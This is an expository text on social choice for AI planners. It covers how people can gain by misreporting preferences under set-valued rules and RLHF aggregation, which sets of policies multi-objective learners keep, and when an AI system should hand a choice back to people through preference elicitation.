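With honest reports, E-admissibility permits X and Y. Suppose Ann says that Y is worth −4 to her instead of 2. Y's weighted sum is then 5.33 at w = 1/3 and lower at every other admissible weighting. Z is now best for w between 1/3 and 3/8, and X is best above that, so the rule permits X and Z.

Whether Ann gains depends on how the planner picks from the permitted options. If the planner draws lots, her expected welfare rises from 5 to 6.75. If the planner uses Levi's security test, she gets Z, whereas she would have got X if she had reported honestly, so lying lowers her welfare by 2.5 points.

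We therefore need an account of when a person prefers one set of options to another before we can say whether a set-valued rule rewards lying. The table applies several accounts to this lie and to a bigger one, in which Ann says that X is worth 15 to her. X is then the best option under every admissible weighting, so the rule permits only X.

| Account | The new set is better for Ann if | X and Z instead of X and Y | X alone instead of X and Y |
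|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Every option in it is at least as good as every option in the old set, and at least one is better than one of the old ones | No | Yes |
| Fishburn | Every added option is better than the whole old set, and every removed option is worse than the whole new set | No | Yes |
| Gärdenfors | Every added option is better than every removed one (if the change only adds or only removes options, it compares them with those that stay) | Yes | Yes |
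| Optimist | Its best option is better | No | No |
| Pessimist | Its worst option is better | Yes | Yes |

Kelly's account suits someone who knows nothing about how the planner will pick. As Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021) explain in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, a change is a gain on Kelly's account only if every lottery over the new set has a higher expected value than every lottery over the old one, for every way of assigning numbers to the options that fits the person's ranking. Fishburn's account suits someone who knows that a chairperson will pick by a fixed order but doesn't know the order. Ranking the options by security gives the order Z, X, Y. Ann's lie about Y backfires under that order, so it isn't a gain on Fishburn's account.

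*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) recounts a theorem by Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg that, when there are six or more options, no complete ranking of sets of options can meet both of two conditions. The first is that adding an option better than everything in a set should improve the set, and adding one worse than everything in it should make it worse. The second, which also seems reasonable, is that adding the same new option to two sets should not reverse their order.

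### Two impossibility theorems

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result about misreporting. It concerns rules that pick exactly one option for every possible combination of people's rankings of three or more options. If every option wins under some combination, and no single person always gets their favourite, then in some situation somebody does better by misreporting.

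E-admissibility often permits several options, so the theorem applies only once a planner adds a fixed method of picking one. If an automated planner always breaks ties the same way and its method is public, Ann and Ben can predict its choices as well as the planner can.

Duggan and Schwartz (2000) extend the theorem to sets in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*. They assume at least three options and rankings without ties, and prove that no rule meets all four of these conditions:

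- **Nonmanipulability.** Nobody can gain by misreporting. A lie counts as a gain if, however the person expects the planner to pick from the old and new sets, some welfare numbers that fit their true ranking make the new set better.
- **Citizens' sovereignty.** Every option is among the winners for some combination of rankings.
- **Nondictatorship.** No single person's favourite always wins outright.
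- **Residual resoluteness.** There is a single winner when everyone reports the same ranking, and still a single winner if one person then swaps the top two options.

Without the last condition, a rule that always permits everything would satisfy the other three. Under their definition, a person gains from a lie whenever an optimist or a pessimist would welcome the change it causes. In the table above, a pessimist would welcome the change caused by each of Ann's lies.

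An earlier version of the theorem replaces residual resoluteness with the requirement that each option sometimes wins alone. *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem* (Ianovski, 2016) shows that this version is equivalent to a simpler statement: if neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by lying, the rule has a "weak dictator", someone whose favourite is always among the winners. The earlier version does not cover rules that always return two winners. *Manipulability of consular election rules* (Ianovski and Wilson, 2016) finds that such a rule can resist lying only if it has a dictator or amounts to two separate elections over different candidates.

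Asking people for more than a ranking of the menu doesn't avoid the problem. Duggan and Schwartz let people also rank options that are not available, which a planner might use to infer how strongly they feel, and their proof still works.

### Why permissive rules are safer

The results are better under Kelly's account. Suppose W contains every weighting and nobody is indifferent between options. Maximality and E-admissibility then always permit Ann's favourite, because it is best under the weighting that counts only her, and they permit Ben's for the same reason. On Kelly's account, a lie helps Ann only if every option permitted afterwards is at least as good for her as her favourite, so only her favourite can remain. Ben's favourite also remains, so the two must be the same option. But then honesty would have led to that option alone, so Ann gains nothing by lying.

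The argument fails when w must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, because nobody's favourite is then guaranteed to escape rejection. Ann can get Ben's favourite rejected by saying that X is worth 15 to her, which counts as a gain on Kelly's account. Narrowing W lets the planner reject more options but also makes lying more rewarding.

Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, shows that a rule is protected from lies of this kind if the winners stay the same whenever someone moves a losing option down their ranking. The rules with this property include the Pareto rule, which keeps every option that no other Pareto-dominates, and the omninomination rule, which keeps every option that is someone's favourite. The top cycle and two narrower rules based on majority votes, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, also have it. Brandt and Harrenstein find that removing losing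 options from the menu doesn't change the winners under any of these five rules.

A rule can also resist misreporting just by returning large sets. If a rule always returns more than half the options plus one, any two of its possible results share at least two options. Someone with a strict ranking likes one of the shared options less than the other, so misreporting cannot produce a set in which every option is at least as good as every option in the original set. Brandt gives this example to show that a rule can resist misreporting without having any other attractive property.

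Fewer rules resist lying under Fishburn's account. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) shows that, among rules that use only the margins by which majorities prefer one option to another, the top cycle is the only one that resists lying, can return any set of options, and gives the same result when every voter is duplicated. Its main disadvantage is that it can include an option that everybody likes less than another.

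Gains from lying are harder to prevent when people are indifferent between some options. The Pareto rule still prevents them on Kelly's account, but Brandt shows that no rule does if it always picks an option that beats every other by majority. Brandt and colleagues add that, in a broad class of rules based on pairwise counts, any rule that prevents such gains and never returns a Pareto-dominated option must return at least one of each person's favourites. If a planner serves a million people, such a rule may exclude almost nothing.

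### Limiting what people can report

People can influence the planner's choice by misreporting their own welfare, by influencing where the limits of W are set, or by changing the menu, as the minister does by withdrawing Y. The planner needs a different defence against each.

One defence against false reports is to allow only numbers from 0 to 10. This rules out Ben's 13 and Ann's −4 and 15, but not Ann's original false 4 for Z. Ben can still get Y under the worst-case rule by rating both X and Z at 0. Under E-admissibility, Ann can rate Z at 10 and Y at 0, which leaves only Z permitted. Her true welfare is then 5.5, slightly more than the 5 she would expect from a fair draw between X and Y.

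Normalising the reports to a scale from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism does, stops Ann from gaining by tripling all her numbers, but people can still lie about options in the middle. The worst-case rule still chooses Z, which scores 0.36 on this scale, while X and Y score 0.33 each. If either Ann or Ben understates Z enough, X and Y tie for first place. A fair draw between them gives Ann an expected 5, so she has no reason to do this. Ben can cause the tie by reporting 5 for Z, which raises his expected welfare from 5.5 to 7.

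Nash's rule also ignores the units, but Ben can still get Y by claiming that X is worth 1 to him and Z is worth 3, with a fallback of 0 for both people. If there are only two options, however, and the planner normalises the reports and treats the two people alike, Ben can change only which option he appears to prefer, and he gains nothing by reversing that.

The planner's method of setting W can also give people a reason to lie. Suppose W runs from the lowest to the highest weight that a panel proposes for Ann. If all the proposals are between 0.45 and 0.55, the worst-case rule chooses X. If Ben joins the panel and proposes 1/3, the lowest sums are 5.33 for X, 5.6 for Y and 5.5 for Z, so the planner chooses Y and Ben gets 10 instead of 4. If Ann also joins and proposes 2/3, the planner chooses Z. Under E-admissibility, the planner may choose X or Y in all three cases. Asking each panel member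 for a lower limit and using the median would be safer for the worst-case rule, because someone whose answer is already below the median cannot reduce the median by giving a lower answer.

### Payments

Economists' standard remedy for lying is to charge people for the effect their reports have on others. Suppose the planner settles on w = 0.6 and chooses X, which gives Ben 6 fewer points than his favourite option would. At these weights, 6 of Ben's points are equivalent to 4 of Ann's, so Ann pays an amount worth 4 points to her and keeps a net 4. Z would leave her with 2.5 after a payment worth 3 points to her, and Y would leave her with 2 and no payment. X is therefore the best result she can get, and she has no reason to lie.

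These payments work because they make everyone want the option with the highest weighted sum under one agreed weighting. No weighting gives Z the highest sum, so the payments cannot make people want Z when the worst-case or regret rule chooses it. The planner also has to convert money into welfare, and a dollar matters less to the rich.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes attempts to use such payments, known as VCG (Vickrey-Clarke-Groves) mechanisms, in training one language model on several people's goals. It also describes payments for answers that nobody can check, some of which reward people when their answers agree with other people's. Rewarding agreement makes sense when several people judge the same answer, but Ben's reports are little evidence of what Z is worth to Ann.

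### Lying to a model in training

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the usual method of pooling these comparisons amounts to the Borda count and so gives people a reason to misreport. The Borda count scores an option by how many others each person ranks below it.

An example from Brandt and Lederer shows how a person can gain by misreporting. Two people rank three answers a, b, c, two rank them c, a, b, and a fifth ranks them b, c, a. The Borda scores are 6 for a, 5 for c and 4 for b, so a, the fifth person's least favourite, wins. If that person instead reports c, b, a, then a and c tie.

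Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove several results about such lies in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They represent each answer by its features and each person by the value they place on each feature. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the answer whose lowest value to anyone is highest, which is the worst-case rule with every weighting admitted. Suppose answer a gives two people 1/2 each, and answer b gives the first person 3/4 and the second 3/8. The method chooses a. If the first person pretends to dislike a feature that only a has, a's reported value to that person falls to 0 and the method chooses b, so this person, like Ann, gains by understating the value of a compromise.

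Misreporting can do serious damage even when the size of reports is capped. Suppose answer a gives everyone except one person a combined welfare of almost 1. Answer b gives that person 0.01 and the others nothing, but has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. If that person claims to care about the feature as much as the cap allows, a method that adds up reported welfare chooses b, and total welfare falls from almost 1 to 0.01.

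The paper also proves that, with k people, any method that makes lying pointless achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. For example, suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite worth 1 to them, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99. Choosing a random person's favourite makes lying pointless but yields a total of about 1, while the shared second choice yields 99.

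The proposed compromise takes the median of people's values for each feature, using cautious estimates of those values. If the model can adjust each feature independently, the limit on what anyone can gain by lying halves each time the number of answers they give quadruples. Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, with enough people and answers, the method approaches the highest possible total welfare. But this requires the median to be close to the average, and it may not be. If 60 of 100 people value a feature at 0.1 and the other 40 value it at −1, the median is 0.1 but the average is −0.34. People in the minority cannot gain by overstating their dislike, but they also cannot show how strong it is.

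The planner has a better remedy when reports can later be checked against the truth. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service that repeatedly retrains a language model on drivers' judgements about traffic. All drivers start with equal weight. After each round, the service checks their reports against official data, such as readings from California's nearly 40,000 road sensors, and adjusts each driver's weight according to their accuracy.

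Hao and Duan prove that reporting truthfully is then the best strategy, even for drivers who want as much influence as possible. The system's total error in excess of the most accurate driver's grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 times as many rounds, the average excess per round is a tenth as large. With the median, or with a common statistical method for estimating people's reliability, this average need not shrink at all. The system also did better than the alternatives in experiments that fine-tuned language models on real data. But no sensor can check whether Z is worth 4 or 5.5 to Ann, so this remedy works only for reports of fact, not for reports of welfare.

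### Can lying do some good?

Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, disputes the usual assumption that strategic voting is harmful. In Lehtinen's models of elections, strategic voters elect the candidate with the highest total welfare more often than sincere voters do, under every common voting rule studied so far. Candidates with broad support attract more strategic votes than candidates with a few passionate supporters and many opponents. Strategic voting therefore lets voters express how strongly they feel, even when the ballot doesn't record it.

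Some of the lies in this section fit that pattern. Ann's lie about Z raises total welfare from 11 to 12, and the lie to MaxMin-RLHF raises it from 1 to 1.125. This is possible because neither rule maximises total welfare. If a rule already picks the option with the highest total based on honest reports, a lie cannot raise that total. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which a lie to such a rule cuts it from 1 to 0.75. Whether Ann's lie was an improvement also depends on her weight, since X is better than Z only if w is above 3/8.

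Lies can also cancel out and hide everyone's true welfare. Suppose Z were worth 7 to both Ann and Ben, and reports had to lie between 0 and 10. If both were honest, the worst-case rule would choose Z, but either could do better by lying alone. If both rate their favourite at 10 and everything else at 0, X and Y tie and Z scores 0. A fair draw between X and Y then gives Ann an expected 5 and Ben 7, a total of 12 instead of the 14 they would get from Z.

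Lehtinen also argues that when people vote strategically, every voting rule violates every condition theorists use to distinguish between rules. The same concern applies to the planner's rules. Under maximality, removing Y from the menu should never make the planner reject X or Z, but this assumes Ann and Ben report the same numbers for X and Z whether or not Y is available.

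## Which policies should a learning system keep when the weights are not fixed?

So far the planner has chosen from a given set of options. An AI system that learns by trial and error has to learn its options, and each may take an expensive training run. If the planner can't say which weighting in W is right, the system has to learn several options, so the planner needs to know which are worth learning and keeping.

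In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule for how it acts in each situation) to collect more reward. With several objectives, it receives a separate reward for each. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam. Farmers downstream want it to store water for the irrigation season, while people on the lake shore want the level kept low enough to prevent floods. Engineers usually combine such objectives into one reward, watch what the system does, and adjust the weights until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that a government should settle.

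An objective such as power output does not correspond to a person, but a system that acts for many people can treat each person's expected welfare as an objective. X, Y and Z are then policies, and X gives Ann an expected welfare of 8 and Ben an expected welfare of 4.

### Two sets of policies

A policy belongs to the Pareto set if no other policy is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A convex coverage set includes at least one best policy for every weighting, and only policies that are best under some weighting. Most early research aimed to find the Pareto set. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), by Diederik Roijers and colleagues, argued that the right set depends on what the planner knows about the welfare function and on whether the system may choose at random.

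If W contains every weighting, maximality permits the policies in the Pareto set, except that its strict form also permits a policy that another equals for Ben and beats for Ann. A coverage set is then drawn from the policies that E-admissibility permits. When several policies tie for best under a weighting, E-admissibility permits all of them, but a coverage set needs only one.

Z is in the Pareto set, because X is worse for Ben and Y is worse for Ann. But no weighting makes Z best, so the coverage set is X and Y. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in a similar position. Two sites each yield a lot of one mineral, and a third yields a smaller amount of each. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but it is not in the coverage set.

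*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends the coverage set as a starting point for compromise when each party has its own weights, because the set contains each party's favourite option. For the two officials who disagree about w, the set contains their favourites, X and Y, but not Z, which is the second choice of both. They can therefore compromise only if they can mix X and Y.

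### Mixing policies

The mixture of X and Y that gives each person an expected 6 is better than Z for both. Roijers and colleagues generalize this: for every policy outside the coverage set, some mixture of policies in the set is at least as good for everyone. A system that may mix policies therefore loses nothing in expectation by discarding the rest of the Pareto set.

A system that acts repeatedly doesn't need to choose at random. Roijers and colleagues give an example of three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. Alternating between the first two is better on both objectives than always taking the third, provided that a reward one step later is worth more than half as much as a reward now. For Ann and Ben, repeating the sequence X, X, Y is better than Z for both if welfare at each step counts for more than about 77% of welfare at the step before. Both then receive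 the average over time, not a chance of it. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, see this as an advantage of automated systems that allocate road space or grid capacity, because they can distribute welfare over time as well as between people.

Averages don't help someone whom a decision affects only once. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be unethical. Hayes and colleagues would rule out any dam policy that could empty the reservoir onto the town below, however good its other outcomes.

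The planner therefore has to choose again between the ex ante and ex post methods. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can be late on some days if early on others, so only the average matters. The other pays a fine for every late arrival, so each journey has to be on time. Under the ex post method, the worst-case rule prefers Z to the mixture of X and Y, so a system that had discarded Z would have lost the best option.

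### When the welfare function is not a weighted sum

A coverage set can lack the policy that the worst-case rule ranks highest. If the system has kept only X and Y and cannot mix them, the rule selects X because Z, its top-ranked policy, is missing.

Other welfare functions raise the same problem. Hall and colleagues discuss a grid operator who must cut the output of several solar producers. The operator could minimise the total cut, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. The operator could instead minimise the largest cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of what each producer may still supply, but neither objective is a weighted sum of the cuts. The table adapts the classification that Roijers and colleagues introduced and Hayes and colleagues extended.

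| What the planner maximises | May the system mix policies? | What it should keep | For Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum with unknown weights | Yes or no | Convex coverage set | X, Y |
| Any function of average results that rises with each person's welfare | Yes | Convex coverage set, as material for mixtures | X, Y |
| Any function of average results that rises with each person's welfare | No | Pareto set, including policies that change over time | X, Y, Z |

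If the planner applies the function to each result separately, even the Pareto set may not be enough, because two policies with the same averages can differ in how often they turn out badly. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for this case.

Such functions can also require the system to remember what people have already received. Suppose the planner cares only about the smaller of two people's totals, and the system can now give them (4, 4) or (0, 5). If they have had (3, 3) so far, the system should choose (4, 4), which brings each total to 7. If they have had (5, 0), it should choose (0, 5), because the totals are then 5 each instead of 9 and 4. A system that maximises a weighted sum can ignore the past, since earlier rewards add the same amount to every option's sum.

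Training with fixed weights can't produce a policy like Z, however many weightings the developer tries. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this by changing the weights while a language model trains. They report that the resulting models outperform those trained with fixed weights and need fewer training steps.

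### Computing a coverage set

Optimistic linear support finds a coverage set with a finite number of training runs, even though there are infinitely many weightings. It adapts a 1988 algorithm for planning with incomplete information. The adaptation works because the weights behave like probabilities that each objective is the true one, when the system never learns which one is.

Suppose that training could produce X, Y, Z and two more unequal policies, P, which gives Ann 8.5 and Ben 2, and Q, which gives Ann nothing and Ben 10.5. The system doesn't know this list. If every weighting is admissible, it proceeds as follows:

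1. It trains at both ends of the range. At w = 0 it finds Q, which scores 10.5, and at w = 1 it finds P, which scores 8.5.
2. It finds the weight at which the best known policy changes, called a corner weight. P and Q tie at w = 1/2, where both score 5.25.
3. It trains at that weight. X and Y both score 6 there, so it finds one of them, say X.
4. X ties with Q at about w = 0.45 and with P at w = 0.8. The system trains first where it might gain more. The highest achievable score is a convex function of w, so between two trained weights it cannot rise above the straight line joining the scores found there. This leaves room for a gain of 0.67 at 0.45 and of 0.30 at 0.8. The system trains at 0.45 and finds Y.
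5. The corner weights are now 0.2, 1/2 and 0.8. It has already trained at 1/2, and training at the other two finds nothing better, so it stops.

Six runs produce a coverage set of P, Q, X and Y, and Z never appears. A planner willing to accept a loss of up to 0.3 could have stopped after four runs.

Only corner weights need to be checked, by a theorem that Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) use in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the score of the best known policy is linear in the weights and the highest achievable score is convex, so the gap between them is largest at one of those two weights.

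A narrower W shortens the search. If w must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, the first two runs find Y and X, which tie at w = 1/2, and a third run at that weight finds nothing better. The system needs three runs instead of six and keeps two policies instead of four. After two runs, the possible loss under any admissible weighting is already at most 1 point, compared with 4.25 with the full range.

These limits assume that each run finds the best policy for its weighting, which large neural networks don't guarantee. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that without this guarantee the method gives no upper bound on the loss. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) still uses an assumed upper bound to decide which weighting to train on next. Alegre and colleagues use a lower bound instead. In each situation, their system takes the action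 with the highest weighted value under any policy it has already learned. This combined policy is at least as good as each learned policy, and the system trains next at the corner weight where the guaranteed improvement is largest. They prove that the search ends after finitely many steps, with a loss that depends only on how far the training runs fall short of the best.

### Small portfolios

An exact coverage set may still be too large to train or compare. A planner can instead keep a small portfolio that always contains a nearly best policy. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, do this for the power means, which range from the welfare of the worst-off person through the geometric mean to the average. Their algorithm starts near the worst-off end and uses one policy until its score might fall below a chosen fraction of the best possible score,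 then adds another. The bound on the number of policies depends on that fraction and on the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but does not grow with the number of people.

The researchers tested portfolios on three problems: sharing aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, choosing which mothers health workers in India should telephone, and sending a taxi along four competing routes. The table shows each portfolio's score on the power mean where it does worst, as a share of the best possible score.

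| Problem | Policies kept and share of the best score |
|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 policy: 71%; 2: 90%; 4: 99.8% |
| Health calls | 1 policy: 92%; 2: 98%; 6: 99.9% |
| Taxi routes | 1 policy: 66%; 3: 97%; 10: 99% |

Small portfolios can take many searches to find. The four disaster policies took 43 searches and the ten taxi policies took 144. A version that makes only one search per policy reached 92% with three policies on both problems. In the aid and health problems, "best possible" means the best within a fixed collection of policies that the researchers had already trained, so the percentages don't measure what further training might achieve.

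Ann and Ben need even fewer policies. For every power mean, Z reaches at least 92% of the best score, and either Z or X is the best policy. The portfolio for this family therefore starts with Z, which the coverage set leaves out.

The same lead researchers have since built portfolios of language models for weighted sums of answer qualities, such as helpfulness and brevity (Kim, Moondra and colleagues 2026, *Many Preferences, Few Policies*). They lay out a grid of weightings, train a model only where they can't show that an existing one is nearly best, and then remove models that the others make redundant. The table compares the largest shortfall from the best score, across 20 to 200 randomly drawn test weightings, with the result of spacing the same number of weightings evenly.

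| Task | Objectives | Models kept | Largest shortfall | With even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safe answers | 2 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| General assistant | 3 | 5 | 0.02% | 13.7% |
| Answer quality | 4 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

In the second and third tasks, each "model" is a blend of models trained for single objectives. The system combines them as it writes, so a new weighting needs no training. In the last task, the algorithm trained only 11 or 12 models, although its grid had 14,911 weightings. The proven upper limit on the number of models is much higher. With two objectives, it could take up to 556 models to guarantee 80% of the best score, minus 6% of the largest total reward. The limit grows exponentially with the number of objectives if every weighting is admissible, but only as a power of that number if each user cares about just a few objectives.

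Spacing the weights evenly works badly because equal steps in the weights don't produce equal changes in behaviour. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a blend with equal weights on the two objectives answered that it is not wrong, which was almost the same answer as that of the model trained only for safety. A blend with weights of 0.70 and 0.30 answered that people generally consider it wrong.

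### Steering one model after training

A provider could also train one model that accepts the weights as an input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that this avoids a separate training run and a separate copy of the model for each new weighting.

The simplest method is to state the weights in the prompt, but this gives little control. *MATO* (2026) compares ways of trading helpfulness against humour and finds that prompting produces good answers but spreads them unevenly over the possible trade-offs. Methods that involve training spread them more smoothly.

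Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, leave the original model unchanged and add a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each objective. The weights on the objectives determine how much of each adapter the model uses and, during training, how much each objective's reward counts. These weights vary during training so that the adapters learn to work together in different proportions. A user can then change the weights without further training.

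On a model with 9 billion parameters, the researchers tried 11 settings between pure helpfulness and pure harmlessness. For 10 of the 11, no other setting was at least as good on both objectives and better on one, compared with 5 of 11 for prompting. Moving through the settings changed the average helpfulness score by 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for prompting. The equal-weights setting scored better on both objectives than all ten models that the researchers had trained separately for fixed weights. The method needed one training run and two adapters, while each set of fixed-weight models needed five of each. However, a method that switches between separately trained adapters covered more of the possible trade-offs on one of the four models tested.

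A setting that passes the test, as 10 of the 11 did, is in the Pareto set. It is not necessarily in a coverage set, because it might, like Z, not be best under any weighting.

The dial setting is also not a welfare weight. Karouzos and Aletras rescale each reward within every group of sampled answers before applying the weights, so a setting of 1/2 doesn't represent a fixed rate of exchange between the original rewards. If the objectives were Ann's and Ben's welfare, the planner could not implement W by limiting the dial to settings from 1/3 to 2/3. The planner would have to measure what each setting gives Ann and Ben and apply the weights in W to those results.

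## When should an AI hand the choice back to people?

An AI system that has learned X, Y and Z doesn't have to choose among them. It can remove every option that is worse than another under every admissible weighting and pass the rest to a panel, a ministry or the people affected. It removes nothing from this menu, so people receive all three options.

No weighting makes Z best, but people may still want it for the sake of equality. The system can point this out and let them decide.

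The case for handing the choice back to people is clearest when W represents a disagreement that some body has the authority to settle. If W represents ignorance of a true weight, people's answers are only evidence about that weight, and they help only if people know something about it that the planner doesn't.

### What one question can do

People may find it easier to answer a question about the weights than to choose from a list. The most useful question is whether a point of Ann's welfare should count for more than a point of Ben's, that is, whether w exceeds 1/2. If the answer is yes, X is better than Y and Z under every remaining weighting. If it is no, Y is better than both, except that it ties with X at exactly 1/2.

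| Does w exceed | Left after a yes | Left after a no | Largest regret that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2? | X | Y | 0 |
| 9/16? | X | X, Y | 0.75 |
| 3/8? | X, Y | Y | 1.5 |

The last column shows the result if the question gets the less helpful answer and the option with the smallest maximum regret is then chosen. Before any question is asked, that option is Z, with a maximum regret of 1.83.

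Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields (2004), in *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions*, use regret to choose questions for company buyers. A buyer cares about price and other features, such as the number of suppliers, but can give only rough limits on how much each matters. The system finds the regret rule's choice and its strongest rival, the option with the biggest lead over it under some admissible weighting. It asks the buyer to compare the two, removes the weightings that conflict with the answer, and repeats until the maximum regret is acceptably small.

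For Ann and Ben, the system would first ask the panel to compare Z with Y, which is the question about 9/16. If the panel prefers Z, only X remains. If the panel prefers Y, the system next asks it to compare X with Y. The method can therefore need two questions when one would be enough, because each question is based only on the current choice and its rival. In simulations with 100 procurement problems, maximum regret still fell quickly after a few comparisons.

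Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, apply the idea to groups. Their system doesn't know the voters' full rankings, so it chooses which voter to ask, and what to ask, according to how much the answer could reduce maximum regret. In a simulation using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, it identified the Borda count winner with certainty after an average of 11.8 comparisons per voter, compared with 20.6 for random questions and 25 for learning every full ranking. On 3,662 ballots from the 2002 Irish election, it cut maximum regret to 18% of its starting value after 5.8 comparisons per voter, while random questions needed 24 to do the same.

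The Borda count came with a rule for comparing one voter with another. The planner instead has to ask about that comparison. Ann and Ben have a reason to answer strategically, so the panel should include people with nothing at stake.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides et al., October 2026) reports a full trial of this approach, from questions to policy. In most earlier studies, people chose which of two patients should get an organ. In this one, participants compared the results of whole allocation systems on six goals: life years gained, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels. They could prefer either system or say the two were too close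 to call.

In the first phase, which lasts up to 30 questions, each answer rules out some of the possible weightings. In the second, the system works through a fine grid of candidate weightings and eliminates those that the answers rule out. The procedure always ends, and the weights it returns are within a distance of 0.05 of the person's true weights when both are scaled so that their squares sum to one. This guarantee assumes that people judge options by adding up weighted goals and never answer wrongly.

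The 26 participants, all from academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. Each then answered ten random questions as a check, and the estimated weights correctly predicted 75.8% of those answers. Most of the errors were on pairs whose estimated scores differed by 0.1 or less, and disregarding those errors raised the figure to 91.2%. Language models that also read participants' written explanations did no better than the weights.

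The researchers averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. In a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current rules. But giving each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain achieved 92% without using anyone's answers. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on precise weights.

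Averaging also hides disagreement. The average weight on waiting-list survival was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A planner could instead keep all 26 weightings as W. The new policy beat the current rules on every goal except distance, which had an average weight of 0.04, so it would probably rank higher for nearly every participant. With a lead that large, a planner can stop asking participants questions long before the fortieth.

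### What paired comparisons leave out

Asking about whole systems avoids a problem that Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify in questions about single cases. Some of people's priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose two benefits can each go to your relative or to a stranger, and you mainly want them to get one each. When someone asks about either benefit alone, you can't tell which choice would be equal without knowing who gets the other. Even a slight preference for your relative then decides both answers, and a system that learns from them gives your relative both benefits. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such questions can reveal a priority of this kind.

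An AI that asks separately about each choice between Ann and Ben could make the same mistake. It should also ask about totals over many choices. The heart study did this, although its questions could reveal only concerns that its six goals covered.

Flanigan and Si's second concern is that people may be torn. In transcripts from an earlier study, in which 20 people talked through three kidney allocation choices each, 18 showed signs of indecision at least once. Flanigan and Si then simulated people who, when torn, tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured whoever resembled them. A system that treated these forced answers as real preferences still chose well on average, losing at most 2.6% of the welfare at stake, but in the worst single case it lost between 17% and 39%.

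Letting people say they are undecided avoids these distortions and can speed up learning. In simulations with moderate levels of indecision, the system's error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a system that received only decisive answers. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may say they are undecided to avoid thinking.

What a system can infer from "I'm not sure" depends on what the panel means by it. Boutilier and colleagues take it to mean that the two options score almost the same. If that means within 0.5 points, a panel that is unsure about X and Y has narrowed w to between 0.46 and 0.54. Flanigan and Si's model also allows for people who are torn because a lot is at stake on both sides. If people feel torn whenever the difference is less than a quarter of the combined weighted gains and losses, the same answer only narrows w to between 0.375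 and 0.625. A system that assumes the first meaning when the second is true will rule out weightings that the panel still accepts.

### Matching confidence to the stakes

An AI that asked people about every decision would be of little use, so it needs a test for when to ask. Hill (2012, *Confidence in preferences*) proposes that the more important a decision is, the more confident a person should be in the preferences behind it. Hill represents confidence by a series of sets of rankings, each inside the next, and the higher the stakes, the larger the set that applies. If some option is at least as good as every other under all the rankings in that set, the person may choose it. Otherwise they should defer the decision to someone else or to their later self.

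For the planner, the sets can contain weightings. Suppose the best guess is that w is 0.6.

| Stakes | Weightings to consider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 only | Choose X |
| Medium | 0.52 to 0.65 | Choose X |
| High | 1/3 to 2/3 | Hand the choice back |

The sets only grow as the stakes rise, so the AI may choose at low stakes any option that it may choose at high stakes. How fast they grow depends on the decision-maker's caution, which Hill treats as a personal taste. When an AI acts for other people, those people or their representatives should decide how cautious it should be.

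The rule requires the AI to hand the choice back even when an option narrowly fails to be best at every weighting in the set. If the medium set ran from 0.49 to 0.65, the AI would have to ask because Y beats X at 0.49, though only by 0.12. A more practical version lets the AI choose an option whose maximum regret over the relevant set is less than the loss from asking.

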